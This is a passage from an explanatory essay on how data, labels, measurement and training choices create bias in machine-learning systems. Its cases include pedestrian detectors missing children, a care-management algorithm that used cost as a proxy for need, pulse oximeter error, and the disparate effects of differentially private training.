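The evidence on age is much stronger. Li and colleagues labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, and all eight detectors missed children significantly more often. The average gap was 22.45 percentage points by day and 25.48 at night, when the detectors missed 63.20 per cent of children. The overall gap, 20.14 points, is smaller than either because a larger share of the adults than of the children appear in night pictures, where everyone is harder to detect. This raises the adults' overall miss rate, so the overall gap understates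 the difference.

The test data contained few children, so the researchers repeated the comparison with random samples of 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of the adults. The gap hardly changed, which rules out the imbalance in the test data as its cause. But they didn't change the training data, so it remains unclear whether the gap comes from children's small size or from a shortage of children in the training pictures.

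Rare situations cause the same difficulty as small groups. In rain, three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians no longer showed a significant age gap, although the average gap was almost the same as in dry weather (21.57 points compared with 21.28). The main difference was the amount of evidence, as there were only 277 rainy pictures and 3,800 dry ones. Fog and snow were too rare to test at all.

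None of these tests involved a production vehicle. Georgia Tech acknowledges that critics faulted the skin-tone study for this, and explains that carmakers' models and training data are not public. A company may have far more pictures than BDD100K contains, and many self-driving cars also use radar or laser sensors, so a car may still avoid a person its camera misses. These studies are therefore better evidence of how detectors can fail than of how often any particular car fails. Cars on sale do seem to have trouble in the dark, however. Streetsblog San Francisco's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports a study that advised against relying on automation alone to detect pedestrians and avoid collisions.

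Researchers are only starting to collect suitable data on wheelchair users. One collection has more than 17,000 pictures of people with and without mobility aids, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that they were all taken indoors, in settings such as hospitals. Liu and colleagues published a dataset in 2026 and knew of no other public one that showed people outdoors with wheelchairs, walkers and canes and also supported detection and tracking. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) adds 467 pictures for testing whether a program can recognise different types of wheelchair, so that automated vehicles can accommodate them. The image-recognition networks in that study did well on clear pictures but worse on heavily blurred ones. It is still hard to find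 a miss rate for wheelchair users on ordinary roads that can be compared with the figure for children.

### Patients with incomplete records

A dataset can include many people from a group and still represent them poorly. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, studied 134,513 participants in All of Us, an American research programme that links surveys to electronic health records. More than half said that in the past year they had delayed care or had trouble affording it. For 29 of 37 conditions, these patients were significantly more likely than the rest to report an illness that was missing from their records. Among participants who said they had high blood pressure, the condition was missing from the records of 47 per cent of those with poor access to care and 41 per cent of the others.

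The researchers then trained a model to predict from the records who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. It identified 66.4 per cent of new cases among patients with normal access to care, 58.2 per cent among those who had trouble affording care and 57.0 per cent among those who had delayed it. When the researchers added self-reported illnesses, the model identified 69.4 per cent of cases among patients who had trouble affording care, and the gaps largely closed. This suggests that missing information caused much of the difference, and that improving the records of the same people can help more than adding records of other people.

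The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because only 0.6 per cent of the 52,046 patients in this part of the study, roughly 310 people across all the groups, developed diabetes. A percentage measured on 100 patients has a margin of error of almost 10 points either way, so the paper's margins of less than one point look far too narrow. The labels are also faulty, because the answers treated as correct came from the same incomplete records.

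A hospital that used such a model could set off a feedback loop. If the hospital offered tests to the people the model flagged, patients with incomplete records would get fewer tests, more of their diabetes would go undiagnosed, and the next training set would make them look healthier than they are.

### Use outside the intended setting

Danks and London's *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* uses two examples to distinguish a sampling fault from use outside the intended setting. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh has a sampling fault, because its makers meant it for the whole United States. A healthcare system built for a research hospital may have had ideal data for that hospital but can go wrong when someone installs it in a rural clinic, where the patients are different. Its recommendations may also depend on staff and equipment that the clinic doesn't have, so it may allocate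 care poorly even if its predictions are right.

Anyone who moves such a system to a new site has to test it there before using it. Barbosa da Silva and colleagues call this problem deployment bias and note that health systems in Latin America and the Caribbean often import tools without systematically checking them on local patients.

Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tested how well a system trained at one hospital worked at another. The system reads the short notes that nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department and flags cases of self-harm. They trained it on 319,288 notes written at the Royal Melbourne Hospital between 2012 and 2017. On other notes from the same hospital and period, it found 79 per cent of self-harm cases, and 79 per cent of the notes it flagged were self-harm cases.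 Over the next four years at that hospital, those figures fell only slightly, to 76 and 77 per cent. At Latrobe Regional Hospital, about 150 km from Melbourne, they were 73 and 71 per cent.

Latrobe's notes were about twice as long, and self-harm there more often involved taking medication. The system missed one patient whose note used a misspelled version of "a lot of pain killers" instead of a clinical term for an overdose.

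As with the American car in Britain, whether the data were adequate depends on the system's purpose. They suited a tool used only at the Royal Melbourne. But Orygen, a youth mental health organisation, uses the system to help monitor self-harm across the state of Victoria, and Latrobe is one of eight hospitals taking part. For that purpose, notes from a single city hospital were too narrow a sample from the start.

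The original system scored 0.84 in Melbourne and 0.78 at Latrobe, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rises as a system finds more cases with fewer false alarms. Training it only on Latrobe's notes solved the problem, with a score of 0.85, but this took six full years of notes, which experts had to label by hand at up to 20 hours per 1,000. Training on both hospitals' notes together gave only 0.81, so pooling the data did not work as well as training a local model.

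Other medical models lose accuracy in the same way. *AUROC* is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has a condition above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Where risk becomes visible*, the AUROC of a model that screens people with diabetes for kidney disease fell from 0.781 to 0.659 when the researchers applied it, without retraining, to patients in another research collection. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that AUROC often dropped by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on patients from outside the data used to develop the models. Only about a third of the studies it covers included such a test.

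## Data: what is measured, labelled and cleaned

A dataset can represent a population in the right proportions and still record the wrong thing about its members. For example, a hospital may want to know how much care its patients need, but its files contain diagnoses, test results and bills. Whoever builds the dataset has to pick one of these as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity of interest, and the model then learns to predict the proxy.

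### How proxies fail

A yes-or-no label for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can be too simple a proxy. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) point out that a hospital can take the label from billing codes, surveillance definitions, doctors' notes or the treatment given, and that each choice yields a different model. A patient whom doctors treated for sepsis but whose bill doesn't list it is a positive example if the label comes from treatment and a negative example if it comes from billing codes.

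People may also measure a proxy differently for different groups. Suresh and Guttag mention datasets that use arrests as a proxy for crime. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so two neighbourhoods with the same amount of crime can get very different labels.

Even when everyone follows the same procedure, the measurement can be less accurate for some groups. Abdelqader and colleagues report that the dermatologists who label pictures for skin-disease models do less well on images of darker skin. A model that reproduced their labels perfectly would repeat their mistakes and still score perfectly in testing, because the same people usually label the test pictures.

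### Why more data does not help

Let h be the care a patient needs in a year, in dollars, and c the amount actually spent. A model trained on c with squared loss, (f(x) − c)², has the lowest expected loss when f(x) equals E[c | x], the average spending on patients with inputs x. Its error as an estimate of need is then

f̂(x) − E[h | x] = (f̂(x) − E[c | x]) + (E[c | x] − E[h | x])

More examples bring the model's output closer to average spending, provided the model is flexible enough, but they do not change the gap between average spending and average need.

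Suppose each chronic illness takes $2,000 a year to treat properly. Patients in group A get all the care they need, while patients in group B get three-quarters of it, or $1,500 per illness. A patient in group B with four illnesses needs $8,000 of care and receives $6,000. If spending on such patients has a standard deviation of $1,000, an average from 100 of them typically differs from $6,000 by about $100, and an average from 10,000 by about $10. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of spending, but that estimate still understates need by about $2,000. If a programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000, patients in group A qualify with three illnesses, while patients in group B qualify only with four.

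More informative inputs can make bias worse. In a population where the two groups are equally large and equally ill, a model whose only input is the number of illnesses would predict $1,750 per illness for everybody. That prediction is wrong for both groups, but it gives equally ill people equal scores. If the model's designers add last year's bills, the model can identify people who tend to receive less care. Its cost predictions improve, but equally ill people now get different scores, even though the model has no data on group membership.

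### A care programme that predicted costs

The best-documented real case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care management, which offers people with complex illnesses extra nursing, appointments and help with coordination. The industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely examine such a product, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to its inputs, scores and objective, and to the patients' later health. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

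The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. These measurements matter because a count of conditions depends on what doctors chose to diagnose and record.

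The algorithm predicted its label, cost, well. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059, and the two groups' costs were similar at other scores too. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients were considerably sicker on average, so an algorithm that ranked people by illness would have selected many more of them. The auditor might have missed this because Black patients already made up 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile, compared with 11.9 per cent of the sample.

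The bias came from the link between illness and spending. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Among people with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including transport, work and childcare problems that make appointments harder to attend, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Kusner and Loftus, in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, note that spending is, by definition, lower when people cannot get treatment.

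Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many patients the bias affected. They took a white patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

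The 46.5 per cent comes from a simulation that used the illnesses patients turned out to have. These cannot be known in advance, so the figure is not an estimate of what a repaired algorithm would achieve. The team also trained three models, differing only in their label, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows what each model's top 3 per cent of patients accounted for.

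| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, down from 16.5 per cent, but the drop matters only if the aim is to find expensive patients.

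Human judgement did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance. If it had enrolled the same number of people with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 29.2 per cent.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients from its national data, more than 70 times as many as in the original study, and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758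 conditions.

The 84 per cent figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the new label included health and the result was also judged by a measure of health. Zink and colleagues found in the All of Us data that people with poor access to care have more illnesses missing from their records. If that was true of Black patients here, the measure, a count of recorded conditions, understates how ill they were, and both the original bias and the bias that remained after the label was changed were larger than reported.

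### Label or objective

Researchers who agree on these facts still disagree about which part of the system was at fault. An earlier summary of the same research, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), attributes the bias to "the algorithm's objective function itself" and says the underlying data were not at fault. Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020), in *No computation without representation*, also call the problem a mis-specified objective function. By October 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues were calling it label choice bias and describing the remedy as a change to the data, and Abdelqader and colleagues agree that "the label was the problem". Pham (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI*, cites the study as evidence of biases embedded in training datasets and recommends, among other things, more diverse and representative data.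 More diverse data would not have helped here, because it would still have used the original cost labels.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "objective". In the earlier summary, it partly means the goals of hospitals and insurers, which were focused on money. In the narrower sense, it means the rule for scoring errors in training, which is separate from the label.

We can tell a fault in the label from a fault in the objective by asking whether the loss would be acceptable if every label were correct. For the care-management algorithm, correct labels would state how much care each patient needed. The loss would then be mostly acceptable, because a model that predicted need with a low average error would be roughly what the hospital wanted, so the fault is in the label. In the earlier example of two pedestrian detectors, every person was already labelled correctly and training still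 selected the detector that missed all the wheelchair users, so the fault is in the objective.

The distinction affects what an engineer does next. One who is told that the objective is wrong might give errors on Black patients five times the weight. In the example of groups A and B, this would change nothing, because a model given last year's bills predicts both groups' costs exactly and its loss is zero under any weights.

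Some systems have both wrong labels and an unsuitable loss. If overlooking a very ill patient is worse than enrolling a fairly healthy one, correcting the labels does not fix a loss that treats the two errors alike. A driving system trained on near-misses labelled as safe can also have both faults.

The test also requires a judgement about the right label, which is partly a moral question. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that one purpose of these programmes is to save money, and someone who thinks that is their only purpose could defend a cost label. Total cost still looks like a poor choice, because the programmes work mainly by preventing crises that lead to emergency care, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would suit the financial aim better, and in the experiment, using it instead of total cost raised the share of Black patients from 14.1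 to 21.0 per cent.

### Pulse oximeters: an error in an input

Measurement bias can also affect the inputs. A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken from the same hospital patients within ten minutes. It examined readings of 92 to 96 per cent, which would not usually cause alarm. At the University of Michigan, the blood sample showed a true level below 88 per cent for 11.7 per cent of these readings from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients. In a second set of patients, from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 per cent.

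Barbosa da Silva and colleagues attribute the error to manufacturers calibrating the devices on too narrow a range of people. Like Abdelqader and colleagues, they warn that it can spread to any model that uses oxygen readings. The evidence for the error is strong, but neither article measures how much it harms a particular model, which would depend on how heavily the model relies on those readings.

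As an invented example, suppose 1,000 patients have a reading of 93 per cent. For 900 of them the reading is correct, and 5 per cent of this group will get seriously worse. For the other 100 the true level is 90 per cent, and 15 per cent of them will get seriously worse. That makes 45 + 15 = 60 patients, so a model given only the reading predicts a risk of 6 per cent for everyone. This is close to the larger group's true risk of 5 per cent, but less than half the smaller group's 15 per cent. Data from ten times as many patients, with the same proportions, would still give an estimate of 6 per cent.

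This fault is more likely to be repairable than a bad label. The outcomes in the example are correct, so a model that also knew each patient's skin tone could learn that a reading of 93 sometimes means a risk of 15 per cent. Race is a rough substitute, because skin tone varies a great deal within any racial group. A model trained on cost labels has nothing comparable to learn from, because insurance claims don't record the care that patients needed but never got. The oximeter example loses its advantage if the hospital uses the oximeter to decide who has deteriorated, because the label then contains the same error as the input.

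Regulators have been slow to deal with pulse oximeters. Trouble with darker skin was first reported nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test on people with a range of skin tones, but did not require it. Sleep Review reports a study of the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device for sale, which found that only 25 per cent of those since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1 per cent before the recommendation. A manufacturer may have run the tests and left them out of the summary, but a hospital choosing between devices can't tell whether it did.

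According to its *Pulse Oximeters* page, the FDA issued a public warning in 2021, held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and published new draft guidance in January 2025. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which was still a draft in June 2026, recommends that manufacturers test more people and assess their skin tone both by eye against a colour scale and by calculation. The FDA also proposes a prominent statement on the label of newly submitted devices that perform comparably across skin tones. Even the final version would only make recommendations, and it would not correct the readings already stored in hospital records, which models learn from.

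Other inputs contain deliberate adjustments. Barbosa da Silva and colleagues give the example of spirometry, a test of lung function, where standard equations "correct" the result for race on doubtful scientific grounds. An engineer who receives only the adjusted results may not know about the adjustment.

### Filling gaps and filtering rows

When engineers prepare data for training, routine steps can accidentally distort how the data represents a group, as Schelter and Stoyanovich describe in the IEEE Computer Society's *Bulletin of the Technical Committee on Data Engineering* (2020).

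Filling in missing values during cleaning can introduce bias. Software often inserts the most frequent value in the column by default. Suppose a hospital has records for 500 men and 500 women, and 50 of the men and 150 of the women left the question about gender blank. Among the completed answers are 450 men and 350 women, so the software fills all 200 blanks with "man". The table now lists 650 men, 150 of whom are women, and anyone who uses it to compare error rates for men and women will get misleading results. If the form offered no other option, non-binary patients who left the question blank are also recorded as men. More sophisticated methods estimate each missing value from the rest of the record, but they still choose among the values already in the column. Schelter and Stoyanovich point out that some blanks have no correct value, such as the home address of a homeless person.

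Deleting incomplete rows avoids inventing answers but removes people from the data. In the same example, it would leave 450 men and 350 women, reducing the share of women from 50 to 44 per cent. Filters that don't select by group can have a similar effect. An engineer who keeps only certain postcodes to get a smaller table may change the mix of ages and incomes, because both vary from place to place. Another might convert names into word embeddings and drop every row whose name has no embedding. The missing names are likely to be rare and non-Western, so the filter removes people from some ethnic groups far more often than others.

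These cases are hypothetical, but Zink and colleagues' diabetes study can be read as measuring the same problem. A model that takes diagnoses as yes-or-no inputs treats a missing diagnosis as a "no", as if the patient were healthy. The gaps in the model's results largely closed once the researchers added illnesses that patients reported themselves.

An easy precaution is to count each group before and after every preparation step. Schelter and Stoyanovich helped develop mlinspect, a tool that helps find changes of this kind. Counting would reveal the postcode filter's effect on age, for example, if the table still includes people's ages. It works less well when the software has filled in missing group values, such as gender, because the column then looks complete. Keeping "missing" as a separate value avoids this problem and lets the model learn whether people who leave a question blank differ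 from those who answer it.

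## Learning algorithm: what training favours

Two engineers can use the same cleaned data, network and loss and still produce models that treat people differently. One may train for longer, penalise large parameters more heavily, or limit how much a single patient's record can change the model. Each of these choices can affect common and rare examples very differently.

### Gradient descent and rare examples

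For each example in a small batch, gradient descent calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Each step then moves the parameters against the average gradient:

θ_new = θ − η × (1/m) Σⱼ gⱼ

Here θ is the list of parameters, m is the number of examples in the batch, gⱼ is the gradient of example j, and η is the step size. The norm, or length, of an example's gradient measures how strongly that example acts to change the parameters. It is usually small for examples the model already handles well and large for those it handles badly.

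Because each step follows an average, training tends to fit common cases first. In the earlier example of 990 people on foot and 10 in wheelchairs, suppose that one parameter matters only for people on foot and another only for wheelchair users. Both start at 0 and should be 1, and each person's example pushes the relevant parameter towards 1 in proportion to its remaining error. If every step uses all 1,000 people and η is 0.5, a step removes 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5 per cent of the error in the first parameter and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 per cent of the error in the second. The parameter for people on foot therefore comes within 1 per cent of its correct value after 7 steps, while the one for wheelchair users takes 919.

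After those 7 steps, the average loss (half the squared error) has fallen by about 99 per cent. If an engineer stopped training there, the model would have barely started to fit wheelchair users, even though the data, model and objective all allow a perfect answer. Real networks follow this pattern less neatly, because groups share most parameters and small batches often contain no wheelchair users.

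### Regularisation shrinks rare effects most

Suppose a model predicts how long pedestrians take to cross a road. It starts from a typical time, which is already well known, and adds w seconds for a wheelchair user. The data include n wheelchair users, who took d₁, …, dₙ seconds longer than the typical time. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, chooses the w that minimises

Σᵢ (dᵢ − w)² + λw²

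Without the penalty λw², the best w is the average extra time, d̄. With it, the best value is

w = n/(n + λ) × d̄

If λ is 10, the model keeps 1,000/1,010, or 99 per cent, of an effect seen in 1,000 people, but only 10/20, or 50 per cent, of an effect seen in 10. So if ten wheelchair users took 4 seconds longer to cross on average, the model adds only 2 seconds. A traffic signal timed using this prediction would give them too little time.

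*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* points out that designers often choose such a bias deliberately to reduce variance in small samples. Suppose individual crossing times have a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The average from ten people then has a variance of 2.5, and halving the average reduces the variance to about 0.6. If the true extra time is 2 seconds, the bias is −1 and the average squared error falls from 2.5 to about 1.6. But if the true extra time is 4 seconds, the bias is −2 and the error rises to about 4.6.

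The argument for regularisation therefore depends on the rare effect being small, here below about 2.7 seconds. With data from only ten people, an engineer can't reliably tell whether it is. Engineers usually choose λ by checking the error on validation data. If wheelchair users are just as rare in that data, their errors have little influence on the choice.

### Private training

A model trained on hospital records can leak information about them. Someone with access to the model may, for example, be able to work out whether a particular patient was in the training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on such leaks. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set E of possible results,

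P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the worst case, the factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Researchers commonly use values of ε between 1 and 10.

The usual method changes gradient descent by first clipping each example's gradient, which means scaling it down if its norm exceeds a threshold C. With C = 1, a common example's gradient with norm 0.5 stays the same, while a rare example's gradient with norm 5 shrinks to a fifth. The method then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients to make any one person's contribution hard to detect.

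Clipping can greatly change the balance between groups. Suppose 95 common examples each push a parameter up by 0.5, and 5 rare examples each push it down by 5. The totals are 47.5 and 25, a ratio of about two to one. Clipping each push to at most 1 changes the totals to 47.5 and 5, a ratio of almost ten to one. The noise is equally large for every parameter, so it also matters more for parameters that only the rare examples move.

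Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed how large the effect can be in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They trained a network to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. The table shows the network's accuracy on the 8s and on the 2s, which had plenty of examples.

| Training | Accuracy on "8" (rare) | Accuracy on "2" (common) |
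|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| With clipping and noise | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone and noise alone each gave 93 per cent accuracy on the 8s, so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining them. A batch of 256 pictures contained only two or three 8s. After clipping, their gradients had a combined norm of at most 3, spread over 431,000 parameters, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 for each parameter. Further training did not close the gap, and it used up more of the privacy budget.

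The researchers found similar patterns in photographs of faces, in tweets and in pictures of wildlife. When they trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. A private model still did well on reptiles, a fairly small class in the wildlife data, so rarity alone does not explain the loss of accuracy.

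The familiar remedy of copying the rare examples or giving them more weight also fails here, because it increases each person's influence on the model, and the privacy guarantee depends on limiting that influence. Combining the two methods without other changes weakens the guarantee.

### Later results on private training

The gap is not inevitable. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) took a network pretrained on 14 million public images and trained it further, with differential privacy, on chest X-rays. At ε = 8, its AUROC was 0.892 on one collection, compared with 0.900 without privacy, and 0.795 on another, compared with 0.811. Private training did not systematically widen the differences between groups defined by combinations of age, sex and race, even for small groups, although the results for small groups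 varied more.

Pretraining alone can't explain why Berrada and colleagues got better results than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did in 2019, because the earlier study also used pretrained networks for faces and wildlife. Berrada and colleagues used much larger batches, which dilute the noise, and tuned the noise level carefully. They suggest that the earlier disparities arose because the private models were inaccurate in general. Their privacy guarantee covers only the X-rays, not the pictures used in pretraining, and they warn that a group may need some minimum size to avoid these disparities.

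A second X-ray study, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, reached a similar conclusion. It used 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients and found only a mild effect on fairness, with no significant discrimination linked to how well the data represented a group.

However, chest X-rays may be a favourable case. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that strict privacy often reduced accuracy substantially. In one study of skin photographs, accuracy fell from 69 per cent to about 43 per cent at ε = 3. The review lists only five studies that examined fairness, and their results depended on the setting. In a study of speech disorders, for instance, private training harmed some age groups more than others. Hospitals that use other kinds of data therefore have little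 evidence to guide them.

Researchers have also tried to improve clipping by adjusting the threshold during training to match the size of typical gradients. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, found that this method, called adaptive clipping, can worsen disparate impact. As the model fits the majority better, typical gradients shrink and the threshold shrinks with them, so clipping removes almost everything the harder examples could contribute.

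Gradient clipping can bias even a simple task, such as estimating the average of a set of numbers of which 60 per cent are near 0 and 40 per cent near 1. The correct answer is about 0.4. Without clipping, each number pulls the estimate towards itself with a force equal to its distance from the estimate. Clipping caps that force at a threshold. If the threshold is tiny, every number pulls equally hard however far away it is. The numbers near 0 then exert more total force because there are more of them, and the estimate moves close to 0.

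Zhao and colleagues address this by setting a minimum for the adaptive clipping threshold. On the digits with few 8s and on a set of clothing pictures, the minimum raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points over adaptive clipping without one, and by 5 points over a fixed threshold. In the clothing data, the classes that suffered were the ones that are easy to confuse, such as shirts, coats and pullovers, even though every class had the same number of pictures.

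*SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) replaces the sharp cut-off of ordinary clipping with a smooth curve and lets the threshold adapt. On intensive-care records, clinical notes and income data, this reduced the difference in loss between groups by up to 87 per cent compared with standard private training. The smooth curve alone can't explain the reduction, because at a threshold of 1 it shrinks a gradient of 5 to 0.99, where ordinary clipping leaves 1, so it doesn't directly help the rare example. In the paper's tests, the curve with a fixed threshold did not consistently narrow the gaps.

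### Easy groups and hard groups

Before training, developers can easily count how many examples a dataset contains from each group, but they can't easily tell how hard each group will be for a model to learn. Earlier research found that networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2023) tested whether training favours groups that are easier for a model to learn, even when all groups are the same size.

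Their method separates how hard a group is from what happens when groups share a model. They first train one model on each group alone and measure the difference in test accuracy, the estimated disparity. They then train a single model on both groups and measure the difference again, the observed disparity. The amplification factor is

k = observed disparity / estimated disparity

Suppose models trained separately on each group reach 95 per cent accuracy on an easy group and 85 per cent on a hard one, while a model trained on both groups reaches 94 and 80 per cent. The estimated disparity is 10 points, the observed disparity is 14, and k, the ratio of observed to estimated, is 1.4. A value above 1 means that joint training has widened the gap.

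Bell and Sagun built their main test from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. A ResNet-18 network could easily tell flowers from aquatic mammals, but had more trouble telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They combined the two pairs into one artificial task, with flowers and carnivores in one class and aquatic mammals and medium-sized mammals in the other. The easy pair and the hard pair formed two groups of equal size, each with the same mix of the two classes.

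The joint network eventually classified every training picture correctly in both groups, though it took longer on the hard one. On new pictures, it was still less accurate on the hard group, by a wider margin than separate training had predicted. Failure to fit the training data therefore can't explain the gap. Over 30 tasks of this kind, Bell and Sagun found that k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, an older, much simpler network.

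| Change | Part of the system | Effect on k |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet instead of ResNet-18 | Model | Falls from 1.19 to 0.84 |
| Wider ResNet-18, with more parameters | Model | Falls to almost 1 |
| Stopping early | Learning algorithm | Rises, since k peaks at about 1.2 early on and later settles slightly above 1 |
| Stronger weight decay | Learning algorithm | Almost none |
| Penalty on how sharply the output changes with the picture | Learning algorithm | Falls below 1 |

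LeNet's low factor does not make it a good choice. Bell and Sagun suggest that the simpler models may be too weak to learn the task, so they do poorly on every group. An engineer who picks the network with the best average accuracy would tend to pick one that amplifies disparities.

The researchers also tested two datasets with more social relevance. FairFace contains photographs of faces that annotators labelled by age and race. The researchers used the same number of faces from each racial group, matched the groups' ages and trained ResNet-18 to estimate age. The model did worst on faces labelled Black. Joint training widened the gap between this group and the others in all but one comparison. When the researchers used faces labelled white as the baseline instead, the gaps were smaller than separate training had predicted.

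Dollar Street contains everyday photographs from homes around the world, along with each household's income. Bell and Sagun divided the homes into four income groups with equal numbers of pictures and trained a model to recognise objects. Joint training again widened the gaps at the expense of the poorest group. This result is weaker evidence than the FairFace result because they could not match the kinds of objects across income groups. The model also relied on features learned from ImageNet, which has few pictures from many parts of the world.

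### Whether balanced data settle the argument

Yann LeCun's critics needed an experiment with equal numbers from each group, and the FairFace test comes close. Gaps between the groups remained after balancing. The estimated disparity separately measures how much harder one group is to recognise, so any further gap that joint training adds must come from something other than group size or difficulty. On CIFAR-100, this added gap changed with the network and the training time, even though the data stayed the same.

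There are still good reasons to attribute the gaps between groups to the data. Equal numbers do not guarantee equal information. Photographs of one group may be darker or more varied, and annotators may judge its members' ages less accurately. Researchers can also balance only the features they have recorded. In the FairFace test, adding data worked best. Using about 1.6 times as many faces labelled Black narrowed the gaps more than sampling the existing ones twice as often.

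Poor photographs or labels would also affect a model trained on one group alone, so they explain the estimated disparity better than they explain amplification. Correcting a bias by changing the data does not prove that the data caused it. In the example with two detectors, changing either the data or the loss was enough to reverse the choice.

The size of the effect is a better reason for caution. If the ± 0.12 is a standard error, as in the paper's charts, the result for ResNet-18 is less than two standard errors above 1 and could be chance. The contrast with LeNet is firmer, but it is evidence about the choice of model. The evidence about the learning algorithm comes from stopping training early and from the penalty on sharp changes. On balance, the experiments refute the claim that balanced data are enough to remove disparities, but they don't show how much the learning algorithm usually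 adds to those disparities.

### Which groups training learns first

Recent theory helps explain why the stopping point matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses training when the data contain a shortcut, a simple feature that usually but not always goes with the right answer. Suppose a detector must say whether a patch of street contains a person. A zebra crossing is visible in 95 per cent of the patches with a person and 5 per cent of those without. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, the starting rates of improvement are

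- R_c + R_s for examples where the shortcut gives the right answer
- R_c − R_s for examples where it gives the wrong one

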